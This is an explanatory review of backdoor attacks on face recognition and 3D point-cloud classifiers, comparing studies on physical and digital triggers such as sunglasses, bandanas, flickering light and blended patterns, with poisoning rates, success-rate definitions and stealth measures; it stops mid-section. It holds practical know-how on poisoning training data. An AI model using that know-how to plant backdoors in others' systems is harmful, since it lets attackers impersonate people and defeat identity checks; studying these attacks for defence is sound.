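# Backdoor attacks on face recognition and 3D point-cloud classifiers: trigger visibility and success rates

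## What is a backdoor attack, and what does its success rate measure?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model during training so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choice whenever an input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and most research since then has dealt with ordinary image classifiers. A smaller body of work studies models that recognise faces and models that classify objects from a set of points in space, such as those recorded by a car's laser scanner. In both cases the trigger can be a physical object, like a pair of sunglasses on a face or a ball in a pedestrian's hand, which raises the questions of how conspicuous it is and how often it works.

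### A backdoor made from sunglasses

Suppose a company trains a model to identify ten employees from photographs. Someone secretly adds to the training data photographs of various employees wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, all labelled "person A". After training, the model still recognises all ten employees without the sunglasses, but it classifies any of them wearing the sunglasses as person A. The sunglasses are the trigger, person A is the target class, and the mislabelled photographs are the poisoned examples.

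Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran very nearly this experiment, with ten volunteers, 3,205 photographs and seven everyday objects as triggers. They followed the standard method, which goes back to a 2017 paper called BadNets, and wrote the training objective as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

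θ denotes the model's adjustable parameters, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label on an example. The first sum covers the n clean photographs, each with its true label, and the second covers the m poisoned photographs, all with the target label y_t.

Splitting the loss into two sums is only a way to describe the attack. A trainer who doesn't know about the attack minimises the total loss over all the data, as usual. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, point out that this is the same loss function that would train a benign classifier. Ordinary training learns both tasks because the two sums hardly conflict. The clean loss is small when the model answers "B" for B's bare face, and the attack loss is small when it answers "A" for B in the sunglasses. A model can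 satisfy both by relying on the face when there are no sunglasses and on the sunglasses when there are. The sums would conflict if many clean photographs showed the same sunglasses with true labels. The sunglasses are also an easy clue to learn because they are the only thing the poisoned photographs have in common, while most of the faces in those photographs suggest a label other than "A".

Wenger and colleagues found that a backdoored model's loss on clean data fell during training much as a clean model's did, so a trainer watching the curve would have little reason to suspect an attack. Backdoors also work without a deep network. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), simple classifiers such as linear support vector machines and random forests, applied to small images of digits and clothing, responded to the trigger as the attacker intended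 in 97 to 100% of cases, while their accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

The sunglasses case is a dirty-label attack, because the poisoned photographs carry false labels. In a clean-label attack every poisoned example keeps its correct label, so the attacker could only use photographs of A in the sunglasses, labelled "A". This is much harder, because the model can learn to classify those photographs from A's face and ignore the glasses. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, restricted the standard method to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed. At 25% poisoning, only one target class gave a success rate above 50%. To fix this, they slightly distorted the poisoned images to make them hard to classify by their content, so that the model relied on the trigger instead.

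### The three measurements

Nearly every study reports three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. If it drops noticeably, the victim may reject the model, and the attack is over before it starts. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, m/(n+m) in the notation above. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

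$$\Pr\left[\, f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\mid\; y \neq t \,\right]$$

where T adds the trigger to an input x, y is the true class and t is the target. The condition y ≠ t leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Not everyone applies it, which causes some trouble further on.

Attackers in this literature generally aim for the highest success rate that doesn't reduce clean accuracy. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), this aim has also shaped how researchers design and evaluate defences.

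### What the attacker controls

Guo and colleagues mainly distinguish attackers with partial control of training from those with full control. An attacker with partial control is typically a data donor. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) assumes one malicious contributor among many to a public collection of 3D shapes. This is a black-box attacker, who does not know the design of the victim's model and never sees the other contributors' data. To match this assumption, the experiments gave the attacker 1,000 of the 9,843 training shapes and trained the victim on the other 8,843, plus whatever the attacker contributed. The attacker in the sunglasses study is also a donor, but can photograph the people the model will learn to recognise and supplies a quarter of the training data in the main results.

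An attacker has full control when the victim pays them to train the model, because they can then choose the data, the labels and the loss function. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume a white-box attacker of this kind in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*. Their procedure alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the trigger, so that each adapts to the other. A high success rate obtained this way is evidence of what a dishonest training service could do. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who only donate data, because they must choose a trigger before training without knowing whether the model will learn it. Both situations are plausible, since the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) lists third-party datasets, training platforms and ready-made models as openings for an attack.

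### Two ways to recognise a face

The ten-employee model does closed-set recognition. It has one output for each person, and it must assign every photograph to one of the ten. Adding an eleventh employee requires retraining it.

An open-set recognition system instead uses a network that turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers. The network is trained to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person. To enrol a new person, the system stores an embedding of that person's face. To check an identity later, it computes an embedding from a new photograph and declares a match if the two embeddings are close enough, measured for instance by the angle between them. According to *DiffMI* (2025), most modern systems work this way, including the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, partly because they can add new people without retraining.

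In a closed-set model, the target is one of the outputs, and false labels tie the trigger to it directly. An open-set system may have to compare people who were not in the training data. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the trigger moves the embedding of one face close to that of another, so the success rate depends on how close the system requires them to be. The sunglasses experiment used only closed-set models.

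### Points without a grid

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, so an attacker can put a small coloured square in the same corner of every image. A point cloud is a set of (x, y, z) coordinates recording the surface of an object, with no rows or columns, and a classifier should give the same answer whatever order the points are listed in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) observe in *PointBA* that patch triggers designed for images therefore do not carry over directly. An attacker has to change the geometry by adding points, moving them or turning the whole object.

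PointNet, the network that many point-cloud studies attack, deals with the ordering problem by a simple device. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, apply one small network to each point separately, which gives every point a list of feature values. They then keep only the largest value of each feature across all the points, an operation called max pooling. In the notation of *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025),

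$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\max_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

where φ is the network applied to each point and ρ is a second network that turns the pooled values into class scores. Take three points with feature lists (1, 5), (4, 2) and (3, 3). The maximum is (4, 5) in whatever order they arrive. On a standard test with 40 classes, Qi and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy with max pooling, against 24.2% for a plain network reading the points as an unsorted list and 45.0% when they sorted the list beforehand.

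The same toy example helps explain why such a network is robust and how an attacker could exploit it. Deleting the point (3, 3) changes nothing, because it supplies neither maximum. In general, if there are K features, at most K points determine the answer; Qi and colleagues call these the critical points. But adding a fourth point with features (0, 9) changes the pooled list to (4, 9). A few extra points can therefore alter the summary of an entire object if they produce the largest value of some feature. Later designs such as PointNet++ and DGCNN, which also appear in the backdoor studies, take more account of the relations between neighbouring points.

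Four datasets recur in these experiments. *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced ModelNet, a collection of 151,128 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 660 categories, gathered from the web. The project's page, Princeton ModelNet, distributes two cleaned subsets. ModelNet10 has ten categories, such as bathtub, chair and toilet, with every object turned by hand to a common orientation. This matters because a slight rotation can stand out as a trigger only if the untouched objects all face the same way. ModelNet40 has 40 categories and 12,311 models, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing.

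ShapeNetPart has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories of very uneven size, with 5,271 tables and only 55 caps. It comes from the much larger ShapeNet, another repository of CAD models (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015). For all three datasets, researchers make the point clouds by sampling points from the surfaces of the models, usually 1,024 per object. The clouds are complete and free of noise because no scanner is involved.

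KITTI is the exception because its benchmark is for finding objects and drawing boxes round them, not for classification. It holds street scenes recorded from a moving car, and its benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation*, lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test point clouds. To use it for classification, Xiang and colleagues cut the labelled objects out of the scenes and sorted them into two classes, vehicles and humans, which left 2,662 small clouds after balancing.

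### Four meanings of "visible"

Papers on backdoors describe triggers as invisible, imperceptible, stealthy or natural, but they use these terms in different senses. A paper may mean that people don't notice the trigger, that it changes the data little by some measure, that it is plausible in its setting, or that no wrong label gives the poisoned example away. The sunglasses meet only the third criterion. They look ordinary, but they are easy to see and change a large part of the face, and anyone who knows the employees could spot that a training photograph of B is labeled "A".

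Only tests with people can show whether people notice a trigger. Triggers are hard to hide on faces because even subtle alterations may be obvious on inspection, according to *MakeupAttack* (2024). For point clouds, Feng and colleagues showed 20 participants an untouched object next to five altered versions and asked them to score from 1 to 5 how likely each was to have been modified. This is a stricter test than a passing glance because the participants all studied computer science, had a clean copy for comparison and knew they were looking for changes.

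Measurement is cheaper, and for point clouds the usual yardstick is the Chamfer distance. For each point in one cloud, find the nearest point in the other, square the distance and take the average; then do the same in the opposite direction and add the two averages:

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} \|p-q\|^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \min_{p \in P} \|q-p\|^2$$

To illustrate the Chamfer distance, let P contain the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let Q be the same except that the last point is (0, 1, 0.3). The first two points of P are also in Q, so they contribute zero. The third is 0.3 from its nearest point in Q, which contributes 0.09 after squaring, so the average over the three points is 0.03. The average from Q to P is also 0.03, and the sum of the two averages is a Chamfer distance of 0.06. Some authors do not square the distances, which gives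 0.2 for the same two clouds. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formula and the scale of the objects match.

Because it is an average, the Chamfer distance is forgiving towards small, glaring changes. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one point displaced by 0.3 would add less than 0.0002, although a viewer might see it at once as a stray dot. The figures from Feng and colleagues bear this out for three older triggers on ModelNet40, with distances multiplied by 1,000:

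| Trigger | Chamfer distance (× 1,000) | Human suspicion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small ball of added points | 4.08 | 4.79 |
| Slight rotation of the object | 5.31 | 3.33 |
| Smooth local warping of the shape | 18.54 | 4.05 |

The ball changes the cloud least by Chamfer distance but looks the most suspicious to people. The two measures sometimes agree, since two newer triggers in the same study scored lower than these three on both. Still, a small Chamfer distance alone does not show that a person would miss the trigger.

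Whether a trigger looks plausible depends on its context. Xiang and colleagues want their trigger to be "scene-plausible". The scanner and any bystander can see a ball near a pedestrian, but a ball is an ordinary thing for a pedestrian to carry. The same ball floating beside a wardrobe in a CAD collection would look out of place.

Turner and colleagues tested how easily false labels can be detected. They planted 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ranked the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images contained about 20 of the poisoned ones, where chance would have produced fewer than one. A person looking through those 300 could see that the poisoned images were mislabelled, however faint the trigger. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, similarly gives poisoned sentences separate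 scores for consistency with the label, naturalness, suspicion and similarity to the original.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

The main studies differ in most of the factors that determine an attack's success rate, so a rate of 95% in one paper and 90% in another may not show which trigger is better.

| Study | Classes | Test inputs counted | Poisoning rate | Trigger at test time |
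|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | 10 people | All photographs with the trigger | 25% in the main results | Real object |
| Li and colleagues | 10, 16 or 40 | Objects of all classes | Up to 5% in the main results | Digital |
| Xiang and colleagues | 40, or 2 for KITTI | One source class | About 0.2%, or 1.6% for KITTI | Digital |
| Feng and colleagues | 16 or 40 | All test objects with the trigger | 10% | Digital |

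Wenger and colleagues report a success rate of 10% for models with no backdoor, so their scale effectively starts at 10%. The model gives each photograph exactly one of ten names, so if every person takes a turn as the target, the average share assigned to the target has to be a tenth. Under the definition that leaves out the target's own photographs, an accurate clean model would score close to zero. For example, suppose the test set has ten photographs of each person, the target is person A, and the trigger makes the model label 72 of the 90 photographs of other people as A. The success rate is 80% if A's own ten photographs are left out, and 82% if they count and the model still recognises them. The gap between the two definitions is larger for weaker triggers.

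The success rate also depends on the number of classes, because a trigger may cause errors without steering the model toward any particular class. Random answers would hit the attacker's target 2.5% of the time with 40 classes, but half the time with two, as in the KITTI experiment, where any error on an input from the other class counts as a success.

Some studies define attack success more strictly than others. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early study that included face recognition, counts a prediction as a match only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, on the grounds that a security system would require this. Other studies accept the class with the highest probability, however low. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) measures success only on inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the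 trigger was added, so that errors with other causes are not counted as successes.

What a success rate measures also depends on which objects the attacker wants misclassified. Xiang and colleagues tried to make the classifier label one source class as one target class, such as chairs as toilets, and measured success on the source class alone. Fifteen poisoned examples among 8,843 clean ones were enough. Li and colleagues wanted any object with the trigger to be classified as the target, a broader goal that needs a trigger able to override the features of every class. The lower poisoning rate in the first study is impressive, but it produced a narrower backdoor.

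The choice of target class can affect the success rate a lot or very little, depending on the attack. On ModelNet10 with false labels, Li and colleagues' ball trigger succeeded between 95.8% and 98.5% of the time, whichever of the ten classes they targeted. With correct labels, its success rate ranged from 23.1% for bathtubs to 64.5% for chairs. This is probably partly because the amount of poison varied. They altered half of the target class each time, which is about 1.4% of all the training data for bathtubs, a rare class, and about 11% for chairs. Many studies report only one target, and their results could fall anywhere in that range. Averaging over all possible targets, as in the sunglasses study, is safer.

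That example also shows that a poisoning rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is given, because half of one class can be a small fraction of the whole dataset. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in speech classifiers, proposes reporting the number of poisoned examples instead. This works well for comparing attacks on the same dataset, but less well across datasets of different sizes.

Triggers also differ in whether they are digital or physical. A digital trigger is added to the file after capture, so it can be identical, or follow the same rule, in training and at test time. A physical trigger is in front of the camera or scanner, where light, angle, distance and fit vary. Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing the trigger objects. Xiang and colleagues simulated a scanned ball by computing where its points might fall. Feng and colleagues state that their trigger is digital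 only and that they did not test whether anyone could build it. A 97% success rate for such a trigger applies only to data files, and a separate experiment would be needed to measure its success rate in front of a sensor.

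## Does a trigger worn on the face work in front of a real camera?

A trigger worn on the face did work in the most thorough experiment so far, provided the object sat on the face itself. Wenger and colleagues used a phone to take 535 pictures of their ten volunteers without a trigger and 2,670 with one, both indoors and outdoors. The seven triggers were coloured dot stickers, a pair of sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (an outline and a filled-in design), a piece of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

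The researchers took three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, that had already learned to recognise thousands of other people, and retrained only the last two layers on images of the volunteers. The table gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy, as percentages averaged over all ten targets, with a quarter of the training data poisoned.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
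|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 94 |
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 98 / 90 | 96 / 90 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 92 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 93 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 95 / 97 | 81 / 94 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 58 / 89 | 85 / 63 |
| No backdoor | 10 / 100 | 10 / 99 | 10 / 100 |

Sunglasses worked almost every time and barely lowered clean accuracy. The paper calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible for every trigger except earrings, which understates it a little. Stickers and tattoos lowered accuracy by about nine points on ResNet50, and a company that expected 99% and got 90% would probably investigate. These accuracies are based on roughly 107 test photographs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

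A poisoning rate of 25% is also high. It adds about 140 poisoned photographs, all labelled with the target's name, to a training set of about 430 clean ones. The target has only about 43 clean photographs, so more than three quarters of the pictures under that name are poisoned. Wenger and colleagues varied the rate on VGG16 and concluded that an attacker needs to control 15 to 25% of the data. The earring trigger reached only 80% success when 40% of the data was poisoned, and clean accuracy dropped to 75% at that rate.

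### Why the earrings failed

The earrings could have failed because of their size, appearance or position. Size is an unlikely reason, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. To investigate position, Wenger and colleagues drew class activation maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a model's answer. In a model trained with the earring trigger, these regions lay on the face whether or not the person wore earrings. This may be because the network was first trained to recognise faces and the retraining changed only its last layers.

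A heat map can't show that a different position would have helped, so the researchers also edited the earring into the photographs at various angles and distances from the centre of the face. They trained three models for each position and found that success fell as the earring moved outwards. They then compared three objects in the middle of the face and away from it, with the sunglasses and bandana moved down to the neck. Each entry gives success, then clean accuracy.

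| Trigger and network | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings, VGG16 | 99 / 100 | 69 / 91 |
| Earrings, ResNet50 | 98 / 85 | 58 / 88 |
| Earrings, DenseNet | 100 / 93 | 86 / 63 |
| Bandana, VGG16 | 98 / 100 | 72 / 93 |
| Bandana, ResNet50 | 99 / 100 | 88 / 66 |
| Bandana, DenseNet | 98 / 94 | 95 / 64 |
| Sunglasses, VGG16 | 99 / 100 | 81 / 90 |
| Sunglasses, ResNet50 | 100 / 100 | 73 / 78 |
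| Sunglasses, DenseNet | 95 / 98 | 100 / 82 |

On VGG16, triggers clearly worked better on the face, and even the earring worked 99% of the time when it was moved to the middle of the face. On DenseNet, however, the sunglasses did slightly better at the neck than on the face, and the bandana lost only three points, but clean accuracy fell to 82% and 64%.

The paper suggests that a model which can't use the trigger instead links the target's name to facial features of the people in the poisoned photographs. The model then misidentifies ordinary photographs too, and in the experiments it tended to misidentify them as the target. This casts doubt on the high success rates for triggers worn off the face. The DenseNet model with earrings, for example, correctly identified only 63% of clean photographs. If all its errors went to the target, it would name the target in nearly half of all photographs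 without a trigger, and some of its 86% success would have nothing to do with earrings. A fairer measure would subtract the share of clean photographs of other people that the same model assigns to the target.

Position doesn't fully explain which triggers work either. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested seven accessories in photographs of ten other volunteers. Its clean-label attack aims to have one particular person mistaken for one other. Earrings again did badly, succeeding 11% of the time for one pair of people and 2% for another. But a hat, which the paper classes as off the face, succeeded 63% of the time for the first pair, compared with 47% for sunglasses. A headband, classed as on the face, reached only 8% for the first pair and 0% for the second. A face mask reached 94% and 59%, and a fake beard 71% and 98%.

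Dao and colleagues suggest that a trigger works better if it resembles something about the target or hides the features the model uses to recognise the wearer. A clean model recognised one volunteer mainly by the area around the eyes and another mainly by the right cheek. Sunglasses made the first volunteer pass for the target 99% of the time and the second 87% of the time. Hiding these features may also partly explain why large objects on the face did well in the earlier study, but it can't explain the results for the small tattoos, which cover very little.

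### Worse pictures and weaker attackers

A camera may be out of focus, or a system may compress the picture before it reaches the model. Wenger and colleagues simulated such conditions by adding increasing amounts of blur, compression and random noise to the test photographs, but not to the training data. Sunglasses and the bandana kept working even when the distortion reduced the model's accuracy on clean faces. Some of the smaller triggers became less successful as accuracy fell. In a more realistic test, they filmed participants in a new setting with a different phone and gave the model still frames from the videos. The bandana succeeded in 95% of the frames.

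One experiment tested an attacker who cannot photograph everyone the model will learn to recognise. The training data combined the ten volunteers with 65 public figures from an existing collection. The attacker could poison only the volunteers' photographs, a quarter of which showed the trigger, and the target was a randomly chosen public figure. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98% and the outline tattoo 97%, but the stickers fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. This result is more worrying than the main one because the attacker needs no photographs of the person they want to impersonate. In a few further tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

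An attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the object. When Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of the sunglasses and the bandana onto clean training photographs, the real objects activated the resulting backdoors about as often as pasted ones did. They tried this only with their two largest triggers, which were also among the most reliable. Pasted pictures of a smaller trigger, such as a tattoo or a piece of tape, might not work as well.

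### Glasses on people the model has never seen

In the main experiment, the same people appear in the training and test photographs. An earlier, much smaller test avoided this. For *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Xinyun Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, first in sunglasses and then in red-framed reading glasses. The model they attacked recognised 1,283 people and had about 600,000 training images. To test one friend, they poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 public images with the glasses faintly blended in. The training data therefore contained no photographs of the friend being tested.

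Results varied widely between people. With sunglasses, two of the five always passed as the target once there were 40 poisoned images, while the other three never reached 100%, even with 200. Reading glasses were less effective. With 80 poisoned images, everyone passed as the target in at least one photograph, but each person had only five, so one photograph changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that there is a workable camera angle for everybody, but five photographs per person are too few to support that firmly. However, their 0.85 probability threshold made the test strict.

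The poisoning rate here was at most 0.03%, hundreds of times lower than in the later study. The numbers of poisoned images were much closer, at 40 to 200 here and about 75 to 140 in the later study. Chen and colleagues also trained on the same number of images of each person, so the poisoned images carried more weight than their share of the full dataset suggests. The later study therefore doesn't seem to show that a physical trigger needs a quarter of the training data. The ratio of poisoned images to real images of the target probably matters more, but neither study varied this ratio separately.

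### When the trigger is out of place

Sunglasses sit in much the same place on every face, but other triggers may shift, tilt or be partly covered. Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured the effect of such changes in *Trembling triggers*, using a published model that recognises 2,622 people and already had a backdoor. The trigger is a patterned square rather than an everyday object, and the original attackers computed it from the network itself, which makes this a white-box attack. With the square in its intended position, the attack succeeded on 89% of photographs of people the model was trained to recognise and nearly 100% of photographs of other people.

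The success rate usually fell as the square's position or form departed further from the original. Moving the square or covering part of it lowered the rate most. Shrinking it lowered the rate much more than enlarging it, and covering its upper-left or inner part lowered the rate more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere. Recompressing the image changed the rate by only about one percentage point. The rate stayed at or above 50% for every change too small for a person to see, so the trigger did not have to be reproduced exactly.

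Eight volunteers then held a printed copy of the square beside their faces in front of a webcam, in positions marked on the screen. The printed square succeeded about as often as a digital one pasted into a picture of the same person. However, the model's confidence was generally lower with the printed square, and the size of the drop varied between volunteers. A system that requires high confidence might have rejected some of these attempts.

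The square worked better in photographs where it did not touch the face than in those where it overlapped the chin or mouth, which seems to contradict the findings on earrings. Pasquini and Böhme traced at least part of this difference to the photographs themselves. The square was always in the same corner, so the photographs where it missed the face were mostly those with small faces, which even the original model without a backdoor recognised poorly. The backdoored model tended to classify these uncertain cases as the target, and the gap between the two groups of photographs was even larger when the square was completely hidden. Moving the square towards the centre of the picture increased success, which fits the findings on earrings.

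The same drift was larger in a model that guesses people's ages, which was right only about 55% of the time before poisoning. After poisoning, it gave the attacker's answer for at least 40% of photographs when the trigger was entirely hidden, and for less than 85% when it was fully visible. The trigger itself therefore added less than 45 percentage points, about half of the second figure.

### A trigger made of light

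The attacker doesn't have to wear or hold anything if the trigger is in the lighting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, used coloured lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many phone cameras record a picture line by line, so the flicker leaves coloured stripes across it. If a victim registers their face under such a lamp, the correctly labelled photograph includes the stripes, and the attacker later tries to pass as the victim under the same light. Anyone who looks at the stored photograph can see the stripes.

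The attack was first simulated by drawing stripes on public photographs, and it counted as successful if it worked within three attempts. The success rate was as high as 88%, including on a commercial face-comparison service. With real lamps, two phones and five participants, it was between 10% and 40%. The participants formed ten pairs of attacker and victim, so the best result was four successful pairs. In ordinary light, no participant passed as another. If the three attempts were independent, a 40% success rate would correspond to about 16% per attempt.

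Distance also mattered. For one phone and one model, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with the lamp a metre from the phone, and never at a metre and a half. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between simulation and reality: they had tuned the light on public photographs that differed from their own, camera sensors add noise, and automatic exposure can change the stripes from one picture to the next. They did not test these separately.

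The physical tests also differ from the others in this section because the light changed the victim's stored photograph, and the face-comparison networks were never retrained. Only some of the simulations retrained the model and so created a backdoor in the usual sense. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about simulated success rates, since success fell from 88% to 40% or less even though the real stripes looked very similar to the simulated ones.

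### Innocent lookalikes

Other people's belongings can set off a physical trigger by accident, a problem that digital patterns largely avoid. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, such as scarves, masks, hats and headbands, and counted how often each one accidentally set off a backdoor. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The system might identify an employee in a woolly hat as the chief executive, which would lead somebody to investigate. Such accidents could be an important way of finding these backdoors, as the four automatic defences that the team tried mostly missed them.

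The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the model had learned that glasses in general do not indicate the target. After retraining without those three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Chen and colleagues found that the wrong glasses never worked, possibly because their training data covered over a thousand people, some of whom presumably wore glasses.

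Dao and colleagues found a related problem with a target who wore black-rimmed glasses in most photographs. A model trained without any poisoned images mistook another volunteer for this person in 26% of the pictures where that volunteer wore sunglasses. Adding 12 correctly labelled photographs of the target in the sunglasses raised this to 75%. An attacker who knows the training data could look for such coincidences. Researchers who don't check for them could mistake errors that would have happened anyway for the effect of their attack.

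### How much the evidence covers

In all of these studies, few people wore or presented a real trigger: ten in the main experiment, ten in the study by Dao and colleagues (all Asian, and nine of them men), eight with the printed square, five with the glasses and five with the lamps. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) added a test with 50 photographs of people with a trigger and 50 without. In several of these experiments, success varied greatly from person to person, so an average over ten people could differ noticeably from the average for a larger population.

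The main study also used conditions that favour the attacker. In most tests its models had to tell only ten people apart, and they could not reject a face as unknown. The study retrained only the last layers, which is common when data is scarce, so it does not show how well the seven objects would work in a network trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues trained one from scratch, and glasses worked as a trigger for some people. They got broadly similar results when they retrained only the final layer of a pre-trained network, which is some evidence that the finding does not depend on retraining only part of the network.

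Research from 2025 and 2026 has done little to fill these gaps. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) studied wearable triggers such as green sunglasses and a red hat, but added them to the photographs digitally. *FIDA* (2026) uses changes to make-up or eyebrow shape, and argues that a camera should preserve these better than fine pixel patterns. That is plausible, but the experiments were digital, and the lamps showed that much can be lost when a real camera captures a trigger.

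In the most relevant new physical test, *SecureGaze* (2025) attacked a model that estimates where a person is looking, which is a different task from face recognition. The attackers trained the model on photographs with a digitally inserted white square, then tested it on people wearing real white tape on their faces. With the tape on, the model's estimates were 8 to 18 times closer to the attacker's chosen direction than without it. This supports the earlier finding that training on a digital imitation can make a model respond to the real object, and extends it to a small trigger. It doesn't show that tape would let one person pass for another, and tape was the weakest of the six on-face triggers when the attacker could poison photographs of only ten of the 75 people.

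## Can a face trigger be hidden in the image or in the face itself?

Sunglasses and bandanas make reliable triggers, but anyone can see them. Researchers have tried to make triggers less conspicuous by spreading a faint pattern or distortion over the whole photograph, or by using something people expect to see on a face, such as thick eyebrows, make-up or a smile. Many of these triggers succeed more than 90% of the time, but in nearly all of those cases the trigger was edited into a digital file. The evidence that people would overlook these triggers is much weaker than the evidence that they work.

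### Patterns blended into the photograph

For *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, the 2017 study that also tested real glasses, Xinyun Chen and colleagues mixed a second picture into each poisoned photograph:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

Here x is the photograph, k is the pattern and α is the blend strength, between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel on someone's cheek has a brightness of 180, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the pattern's brightness at that spot is 30. With α = 0.02, the new value is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 180 = 177, a change nobody would notice. With α = 0.2, it is 150, and a viewer might well see the darker patch.

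The researchers tried a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a picture of random noise as triggers. Judging by eye, they found that at a strength of 0.2 Hello Kitty was visible in the photograph like a watermark, but the noise was still hard to notice.

An attacker can also use a different pattern strength in training than at test time. A faint pattern is less likely to be noticed if someone looks through the training photographs, and a stronger one is more likely to activate the backdoor at test time. The table shows some results for the 1,283-person model from the glasses test, which had a clean accuracy of 97.8% before poisoning. All figures except the strengths and counts are percentages.

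| Pattern | Strength in training | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at test strength 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 97.3 | 37 | 83 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 97.1 | 93 | 99.9 | – |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 97.8 | 2 | 54 | 97 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.7 | 14 | 93 | 100 |

With 115 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of about 0.02%, the noise trigger worked 97% of the time, but only when it made up half of the test picture, enough for anyone looking to see that something was wrong. When the noise stayed at its training strength of 0.2, the attack needed ten times as many poisoned images to succeed more than 90% of the time. The blending therefore hides the trigger mainly from people who inspect the training data, and less well from people who see the picture an attacker presents to the finished system.

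Chen and colleagues' often-cited success rate of above 90% with about 50 poisoned examples comes from pictures of glasses rather than patterns that cover the whole image. They added purple sunglasses to 57 training photographs at a strength of 0.2, then tested the model on faces with the same sunglasses at full strength. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

With 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time using large black-framed glasses, and black frames generally needed about ten times as many examples as the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

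The number of examples also depended on the network. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network that already recognised faces, the Hello Kitty trigger needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach a 93% success rate, while the noise trigger reached 99.9% with 11. A figure such as "50 examples" therefore applies to one trigger on one network and is a poor guide to blending in general.

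### Do faint triggers fail on faces?

Researchers have developed fainter triggers for ordinary image classifiers. One method, WaNet, warps the picture slightly. Another, ISSBA, uses a neural network to hide short text in the picture as faint noise, so the trigger differs between pictures. According to *MakeupAttack*, many such attacks weaken on face recognition. One proposed reason is that photographs of the same person vary so much in pose, lighting and background that a model may overlook a faint trigger.

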